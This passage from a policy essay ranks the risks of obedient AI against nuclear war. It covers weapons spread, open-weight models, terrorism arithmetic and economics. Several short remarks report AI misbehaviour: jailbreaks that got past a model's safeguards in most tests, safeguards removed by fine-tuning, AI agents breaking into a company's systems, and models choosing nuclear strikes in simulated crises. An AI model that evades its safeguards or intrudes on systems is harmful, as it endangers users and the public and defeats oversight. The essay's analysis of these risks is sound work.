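Even if MAIM worked, it would only buy time. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades. They also acknowledge that AI development may one day need fewer or smaller datacentres, leaving fewer obvious targets to watch or attack.

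### Orders that a person might refuse

Barak expects several dangers to accompany progress towards obedient AI. People might deploy systems that almost always obey and discover the exceptions too late. Countries might race to build deadlier weapons and have an incentive to use them first. Governments might use AI to watch and control their citizens, and many people could lose out economically before the benefits reached them.

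If AI reliably obeys, exceptions to obedience are no longer a danger. The arms race falls under war between states, and surveillance falls under domination by one controller. Barak doesn't rank the two. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* leaves open whether misaligned AI, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the greatest of the AI risks it considers. If obedience rules out misaligned AI, totalitarian rule is the main alternative to nuclear war as the greatest risk on that list.

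Barak also worries about obedience itself. He writes that governments would not willingly deploy an AI that would refuse to launch a nuclear weapon, as he says Petrov did. The example is slightly wrong, because Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to launch missiles. An obedient AI with good judgement might also have doubted a warning of five missiles, because it would understand that its controllers wanted to hear about real attacks. Obedience rules out a different kind of refusal, in which an officer will not carry out an attack that a leader has knowingly ordered. Barak proposes keeping people in charge of the most serious decisions, without letting them become rubber stamps, and requiring government AI to put the law first.

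AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand a nuclear launch to a machine. Leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved nuclear decisions.

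That argument is persuasive for an ordinary decision to attack, but less so for retaliation. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes authority to launch down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A leader who expects an enemy to try to kill him first has a selfish reason to automate retaliation.

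Soldiers' ability to refuse may matter more in conventional forces, where militaries are adopting AI quickly. A leader with obedient drones and planning systems would need fewer willing people to start a conventional war, which could then become nuclear.

### Warning time and hidden submarines

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without anyone fighting over AI. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* offers a crude way to think about this. If we know very little about how AI will change the risk, a tenfold decrease may seem as likely as a tenfold increase. A present risk of 1 per cent over some period would then become either 0.1 or 10 per cent, and the average of the two is about 5 per cent, five times the original risk. Nobody has shown that the two changes are equally likely, but the example illustrates why uncertainty about AI's effect on the risk is not reassuring.

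Better AI could help find hidden weapons, a search the Modern War Institute describes as a contest between hiders and finders. It might locate submarines from tiny temperature changes or from their wakes. Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance that at least one survives is still 65 per cent, and one submarine carries enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 per cent per submarine, the chance of a survivor falls to about 10 per cent. A first strike therefore needs almost perfect detection. But a country that merely feared such detection might put its missiles on higher alert or plan to launch them sooner.

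The side hiding its weapons can use AI too. Underwater drones could imitate submarines, and fake images could mislead an enemy watching by satellite. The Modern War Institute expects any decisive lead in this contest to be short and hard to recognise. That uncertainty could push governments into an arms race, but it could also discourage a surprise attack, because no attacker could be sure of having found every weapon.

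Less time to respond makes false alarms more dangerous. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide on a response. Hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. By the formula in the fault-tree model of inadvertent war, if operators take an average of 3.5 minutes to explain a false alarm, 1.4 per cent of false alarms would still be unexplained after 15 minutes, and 24 per cent after five. If AI cut the average to one minute, only 0.7 per cent would be unexplained after five, half the share left after 15 minutes at the slower average. AI could therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether governments use it for faster weapons or better warning. Gliders would also change little for a country that enemy submarines can already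 strike within a few minutes.

Commanders might trust AI too much. AI Frontiers describes a King's College London study in which language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, but argues that leaders would not blindly follow such advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, is less confident, and says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Obedience would not solve this problem, because an honest, obedient AI can still give bad advice.

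### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss these dangers while competing harder. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). One investor quoted by The Straits Times asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the calls.

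Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, in which Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

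If both sides kept to it, the understanding could reduce the risk of inadvertent war, but it would do little to prevent a deliberate one. A leader who ordered an obedient AI to attack would be a human involved in the decision, so the attack would comply with the understanding.

The agreement also does not reduce the fear of falling behind. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign datacentres that Chinese companies could rent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*), which would give a Chinese official who believed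 him a reason to speed up.

Some people want to slow development instead. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He called for "meaningfully different actions" from AI researchers, but did not ask for a pause in the passages VOA quoted. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, but also that "we have to be careful".

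Wang's warning is about losing control of AI, which reliable obedience would prevent. If AI is obedient, the reason to slow down would be to give governments time to work out how to live with one another's systems. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a lasting slowdown would help with that, but that a temporary pause could backfire if some states worked on AI in secret or if progress afterwards was more explosive. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break a voluntary moratorium, because each would fear that others were working in secret. A slowdown that both sides could verify would require inspections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

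## Does AI spread too easily for the nuclear ranking to hold?

War between governments was the largest nuclear danger partly because hardly anyone else could get fissile material. If obedient AI requires nothing that hard to get, many small groups could own it. The combined danger from these groups might then exceed the danger from war, even if war became no less likely.

### Chips, weights and datacentres

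A bomb programme needs fissile material, a weapon design, and a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. An AI project needs chips, a datacentre to train the model, and the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Each AI input roughly corresponds to a nuclear one.

| Input | Can governments deny it? | Can people copy it? | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by guarding a limited number of sites | No | At the source, but hardly once stolen |
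| Advanced chips | Partly | Only with factories that very few companies have | In large clusters, but not singly |
| Weapon design | No | Yes | No |
| Model weights | Only while the developer keeps them secret | Yes, at almost no cost | No |
| Enrichment plant | Largely | Slowly and expensively | Usually, though Iraq hid its programme for years |
| Large datacentre | Largely, by controlling chips | Slowly and expensively | Yes |

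In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn use "excludability" to mean how far access to a resource can be restricted. They argue that no input to AI is as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, while Nvidia dominates their design. This appears to be a narrower bottleneck than fissile material, which 24 countries still held in weapons-usable form in 2016.

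In practice, chips are harder to guard than plutonium because ordinary businesses buy them in huge numbers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Nobody thinks plutonium is smuggled on that scale. Most of the chips presumably went to companies in a rival state, though, so the smuggling is better evidence about the race between governments than about terrorists.

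The biggest difference is that someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only the hardware to run it, while someone with a perfect bomb design still has to build the bomb. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that it is relatively easy to notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little more training. An obedient open-weight model would therefore obey whoever ran it, even if its developer had taught it to put the law first.

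Datacentres are also a weaker point of control than enrichment plants. A country has to enrich more uranium for every new uranium bomb, but a developer trains a model once, and copies of it run on much smaller machines. Control over the largest datacentres limits who can build the most capable AI, but does little to keep others from having last year's models. Inspectors also lack a clear line between civilian and military use. A power station does not need bomb-grade uranium, so making it is strong evidence that a government wants a bomb. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

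Computing power remains concentrated. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply. Governments and large companies can therefore run far more copies of a model than a small group can, and they can usually run better models.

### How far behind are the copies?

A nuclear bomb built in 1950 would still destroy a city, whatever weapons its target had acquired since. Horowitz and Kahn describe the strategic value of nuclear weapons as binary, because a country either has them or doesn't, and the value of AI as continuous. An old AI model might achieve little against defenders who had a much better one, so the danger from small groups depends partly on how far their models lag behind the best ones.

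Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. It measured this gap on an index of general capability, and the skills that matter for attacks could spread at a different pace.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested those skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, using 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight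 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different measure and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Because the two studies tested different models in different ways, they do not show that the gap has widened again.

The open models were also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

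A lag of a few months can still leave a large gap when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders.

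Open models do eventually gain the abilities of frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They are not neutral, because they published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and North Korea, the ninth of today's nuclear states, tested its first after 61 years.

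### The forecasts of the 1960s

Officials once expected the bomb to spread quickly as well. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. His forecast drew on a secret study by McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and then dismantled them. The other four never built any.

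Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk that the forecasters mistook a political barrier for a technical one. Even poor countries could build a bomb if they were willing to pay for it, but most of those that considered doing so decided against it. He gives four reasons:

- The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies who did without the bomb.
- From 1974, supplier countries agreed on which exports required international inspection.
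- Sanctions, and occasionally air strikes, threatened governments that cheated.
- Almost every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and having the bomb came to look disreputable.

These reasons carry over badly to small groups. Nobody can offer a terrorist group a security guarantee, and a group that wants to kill large numbers of people will not care about its reputation. They also carry over badly to companies and governments, most of which want AI for its ordinary uses. Nuclear controls also depended on having something to control. Robichaud concludes that regulators need to find the choke point, and thinks that in AI it is most likely computing power. Controlling computing power could work for training the most capable models, but not for copies of models that developers have already published.

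The failed nuclear forecasts are still a reason for caution about predicting that AI will spread. But Kennedy was predicting what governments would choose to do, while the evidence about AI includes a model, GLM-5.3, that people can already download.

If AI spreads to many governments as well as to terrorists, it could make war more likely too. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that might fight each other, and 25 would form 300, though most of those pairs would have no quarrel. Easy copying doesn't automatically move terrorism above war in the ranking, because it adds to the risk of both.

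### Gas and germs

Nuclear weapons are unusually hard to make. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to make, and terrorists have used them, so these weapons are a better test of whether small groups become a greater danger than states once they can get a weapon.

| Use | Deaths, roughly |
|---|---|
| Poison gas in the First World War | 90,000 |
| Japanese germ warfare in China, 1930s and 1940s | Tens to hundreds of thousands |
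| Iraqi gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds, 1980s | 20,000 or more |
| Anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant, 1979 | At least 66 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attacks, 1994 and 1995 | 22 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | 5 |

Even without the Japanese attacks, whose death tolls are very uncertain, states killed at least 110,000 people, about 4,000 times as many as the 27 killed in the two terrorist campaigns. Insurgent attacks with chlorine and other chemicals in Iraq and Syria might add a few hundred deaths to the terrorist total. The table also leaves out the Holocaust, in which the German state murdered more than two million people with gas. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so even that attack depended on a government programme.

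Aum Shinrikyo is the most instructive case, because it had trained chemists and a lot of money, and was willing to kill indiscriminately. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and injured thousands, but its attempts to use biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. The cult had access to materials but lacked competence, and it worked in haste and in secret. Mueller thought the same obstacles would stop nuclear terrorists even if they had the uranium.

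The precedent therefore supports ranking states first, but it also gives reason to worry about AI. Aum lacked skilled and reliable help, which obedient AI would supply. It could do the work of dozens of experts without the risk that one of them would go to the police. Aum's failure was also partly luck. The historical ratio of several thousand to one comes from weapons that mostly killed the people they were aimed at, so it may not apply to a contagious disease, which has no obvious limit on its death toll.

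### Does AI make small groups more capable?

In the best experiment on this so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out basic biology tasks in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, its chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or a fairly large one.

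That result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about trained people or later models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at solving laboratory problems. Both results can be true because a person can get excellent advice and still lack the practical skill to follow it. How long that lack of skill will remain a barrier is one of the main uncertainties about small groups. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Training more physicists does too, and people don't treat physics degrees as weapons.

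Computer crime needs no laboratory, so the effects of AI's spread should appear there first, and they have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did only what ordinary criminals could already do, but they did it faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In late November an attack disrupted the online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, though payments continued. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled, but the government has not named the attackers or the tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

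None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. Governments use the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. So far AI has made many small attacks easier, but there is little sign of small groups causing harm on the scale of a war.

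### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In the 1930s nobody knew whether releasing the energy of the atom would take a huge industrial effort. In a scenario he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that releasing it had turned out to be easy, so that anyone could have built a nuclear weapon at home from common materials.

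Such a world would be in danger even if almost everyone was decent. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not mind dying, a population of 8 billion would contain 8,000 such people. If one in a hundred of them succeeded each year, the world would lose 80 cities a year. Deterrence would not stop them, because they would have nothing they wanted to protect. War between states would no longer be the greatest danger, even though nobody had become more aggressive and no government had changed its policy.

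Bostrom thinks a civilisation could survive this only with a strong form of global government and policing that can watch nearly everyone and intervene before an attack. Both would make it much easier for one controller to dominate. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin describes the same problem as a route to totalitarian rule, in which surveillance that governments do need against terrorists gradually expands beyond that purpose.

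Obedient AI is not an easy nuke by itself, because a model is software. To kill a million people, someone would have to turn its output into something physical or disable systems on which many lives depend. But someone could use AI to find an easy nuke, or to make an existing weapon easy to build or use. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot rule this out by testing the model at release, because users can keep modifying it and combining it with other tools.

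### How many groups would equal a war?

The point at which small groups would overtake states is easy to calculate once someone has chosen the inputs. The median expert's forecast in the 2024 survey, a 5 per cent chance of at least 10 million deaths, comes to at least 24,000 expected deaths a year when spread over its 21 years. Suppose that each capable hostile group has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of killing a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths per group, so 24 groups would be as dangerous as state war:

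24,000 / (0.001 × 1,000,000) = 24

The 0.1 per cent and the million deaths are invented, so the table below shows how the answer changes under different assumptions. Each row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumption | Expected deaths per group per year | Groups needed to equal war |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 24 |
| Defences halve the chance of success | 500 | 48 |
| Defences also cut the toll to 200,000 | 100 | 240 |
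| One successful attack in 100 kills a billion | about 11,000 | about 2 |
| Superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of war | 1,000 | about 5 |
| A war kills 360 million, not 10 million | 1,000 | about 860 |

Two groups, the number in Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism, would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year in the starting case, a twelfth of the 24,000 expected from war. The war figure is a minimum, and AI might make war more likely or deadlier, so it could take hundreds of groups to match it. The most worrying row is the one with a billion deaths. If even a small share of successful attacks could kill that many people, a couple of groups would be enough, and improvements that only made ordinary attacks less deadly would hardly help.

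Samuel Martin reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. He ranks war as the biggest threat from the misuse of advanced AI because it has the clearest routes to mass destruction. He considers most slower social damage less severe, but makes the same exception for the spread of dangerous weapons. His scores are weak support, since he describes them as initial intuition.

Defences can improve as quickly as attacks, at least for software. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos,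 of the safety group SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Papadatos's point matters more for biology than for software, because a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, though many owners will be slow to install it.

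Over time, the ranking depends on whether defences improve faster than capable groups multiply. Suppose there are two such groups now, their number doubles every year, and defences reduce the harm from each by 30 per cent a year. Total expected harm then grows by 40 per cent a year and passes the 24,000 for war in the eighth year. If defences instead halved the harm from each group every year, the total would stay at 2,000 even as the number of groups doubled. Nobody has measured either rate. The lag of four to seven months that AISI found is how long defenders have each new capability before attackers can use it without safeguards. Z.ai, DeepSeek and other developers of open models largely decide how long that lag lasts.

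## How does AI's role in the economy change the ranking?

Z.ai and its competitors build AI because customers pay for it, whereas nuclear warheads never had a civilian market. That difference may change the ranking even if few customers misuse what they buy. Nuclear technology has a civilian use in power stations, but Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write in AI Frontiers that it supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so governments give up far more by restricting it than by restricting nuclear technology. They also lack the obvious dividing line between peaceful and military use that nuclear inspectors had.

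### Reactor fuel and bomb material

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments never created the large pool he described, but they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States gave reactors, fuel or training to dozens of countries. The recipients promised not to use this help to make weapons, and most later accepted IAEA inspections.

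The bargain worked because reactors and bombs need different material. Fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. A country can run power stations for decades without owning any bomb material, as long as it does not enrich uranium further or separate plutonium from used fuel. Klyman and Piliero describe American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on these terms.

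To check that governments keep the bargain, the IAEA compares the nuclear material they declare with what its inspectors, seals and cameras find. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and tries to detect a loss of that size in time for others to react. This is fairly easy at a power station, where the fuel arrives in large assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at a plant that separates plutonium. A large one handles about 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

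The gap between reactor fuel and bomb material was never very wide. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, and enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes more than half the work of enriching it to 90 per cent. The plutonium for India's 1974 test, which India described as peaceful, came from a research reactor that used American heavy water and that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But a government that wanted a bomb still had to take a physical step that a power station did not require.

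AI has no such step between civilian and military use. A hospital could use a model to plan its staffing and an army could use the same model to plan an attack. The two copies would have identical weights and differ only in their orders, so an inspector would have to read the orders, which neither a hospital nor an army wants to show to outsiders. An obedient AI would answer the inspector's questions only if its controllers allowed it.

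### What it costs to hold back

A government that gives up a warhead loses no income. The sums at stake in AI are already larger than those for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* corrects an earlier estimate of $70 billion for OpenAI and warns that the two companies calculate run rate differently. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figure for total AI investment, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons provides the estimate of nuclear spending.

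| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, October 2026 | about 81 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate, September 2026 | about 50 billion |
| Capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX | up to 828 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, all nine states, 2024 | about 100 billion |
| American defence budget | about 1 trillion |

Some of the $828 billion pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, five companies are spending several times as much on new facilities as nine governments spend on nuclear weapons.

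A company that paused training could still sell its existing models, so it would not lose all this revenue at once. But the companies have borrowed and signed contracts on the assumption of growth. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is roughly $100 billion a year, more than its current run rate. The company told investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It could still afford a pause of a year or so. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts its November share sale at more than $107 billion.

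Income from paying customers reduces fatigue, the term in Richardson's equations for the drag of cost on a build-up. In the stable example used earlier, each country had a reaction coefficient of 0.2 per year and fatigue of 0.3. If sales cut fatigue to 0.15 in both countries, *ab* falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. This is less than *kl*, at 0.04, so the race becomes a runaway. The equations fitted the warhead race badly, so the example only illustrates how income could matter.

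Investors may tire of AI spending instead. In their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. In a November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI builders to announce a spending cut within six months. The builders' customers seemed less worried. None of 180 technology executives at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budget, although they answered before share prices fell in the autumn.

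### Companies in the race

Governments set the pace of the nuclear arms race and paid for it. DuPont, which built the American plutonium reactors during the Second World War, took a fee of one dollar. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built.

Commercial racing is not very dangerous in itself, because losing customers gives a company no reason to use force. It matters for the ranking because it speeds up the technology that governments compete over, and because no single company can slow it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it was developing AI safely, and their new company became another competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

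After Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI has already given up releasing GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. But both examples concern AI that might disobey. If AI reliably obeyed, a company would lose its main selfish reason for caution, and most of the remaining danger would come from how customers and governments used the product.

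### A lead that grows by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn's argument that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas the bomb's is binary, is also relevant to the risk of war. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, provides the relevant history. Ding argues that with general-purpose technologies, the country that rises is the one that spreads them most widely through its economy, not the one that dominates the invention of new industries, as many writers assume. Spreading them this way takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through many industries and became the most productive economy. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States.

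A gradual shift of this kind gives the weaker country less reason to attack, because the stronger one can afford to buy it off. Suppose two countries share 10 units of wealth a year for ten years, or 100 in total, and the weaker could win 20 of them by attacking now. After a year, 90 units are left.

- If AI gave its rival a sudden, decisive lead, the weaker country could win only 5 per cent of the 90, or 4.5. The rival would have to pay it 15.5 in the first year to make waiting worthwhile, but there are only 10 units to share.
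- If the lead grew slowly, the weaker country's prospects might slip from 20 to 18.5 per cent. It could still expect to win 16.65 by attacking a year later, so a payment of 3.35 would be enough.

Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception. Superintelligence, which they call ambiguous and unproven, might give its creator a lasting advantage, and the shift would then be sudden. AI might also spread faster than machine tools did, because it could do much of the engineering that adoption requires. Some companies are trying to build AI that improves itself, which could cause a sudden shift and make Ding's history a poor guide.

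Gradual advantages can also end in conquest. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, counting former colonies, and more than 84 per cent in 1914. Most of the people they conquered in that period never faced one obvious moment when they had to resist or lose the chance. By the time the gap in steamships and rifles was plain, resistance was usually hopeless. Slow change therefore reduces the motive for a surprise attack on a superpower more clearly than it reduces the risk of domination.

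### Does trade keep the peace?

If two countries both earn a great deal from AI and from selling each other what it produces, both would lose those gains in a war. Norman Angell made a general version of this argument in *The Great Illusion* (1910), holding that conquest no longer paid because an invader would destroy the credit and commerce that modern wealth depended on. In 1913 Britain was Germany's largest export market, and a year later they were at war. Angell had called war foolish, not impossible, but the case shows that heavy trade is not enough to prevent it.

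Statistical evidence on whether trade reduces conflict is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that countries that traded heavily had fewer armed disputes with each other between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that extensive trade went with more disputes between 1870 and 1938. The effect of trade is hard to isolate because governments that expect to fight may trade less beforehand, and nuclear deterrence may explain some of the later peace.

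Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the findings in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that trade discourages leaders from going to war only while they expect the trade to continue. In an example with invented numbers, trade is worth 60 to a country, being cut off is worth −40, and a war is worth −10 on balance. If the chance that trade continues is *p*, peace is worth 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 40, so war looks better once *p* falls below 30 per cent. A country that had never depended on the trade would lose nothing by staying at peace, so it would have no reason to fight. Japan in 1941 fits this account fairly well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked in December.

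Advanced chips may now play a similar role. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) summarises an interview in which Thompson, a technology analyst, argued that restricting China's access to chips could backfire. If China could not buy from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, it might disable the company rather than accept permanent inferiority in AI. Disabling TSMC would be a desperate step, because it could start a war with the United States and would still not get China the chips. But export controls remove one of China's reasons for wanting TSMC's factories intact.

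Shifts in economic power are a separate worry. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Both cases since 1945 ended peacefully, as did the one in which the United States overtook Britain. Critics dispute which cases belong on the list, and 16 cases chosen by one author cannot give a reliable rate of war.

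None of this evidence shows how large AI's effect would be, or even its direction. AI might also make countries less dependent on each other, by letting them produce at home what they now import. This uncertainty affects the comparison with small groups. If shared gains halved the earlier estimate of 24,000 expected deaths a year from state war, it would take 12 capable groups to match that toll in the starting case, instead of 24. If a rapid shift in power doubled the estimate, it would take 48.

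### Hospitals and armies on the same machines

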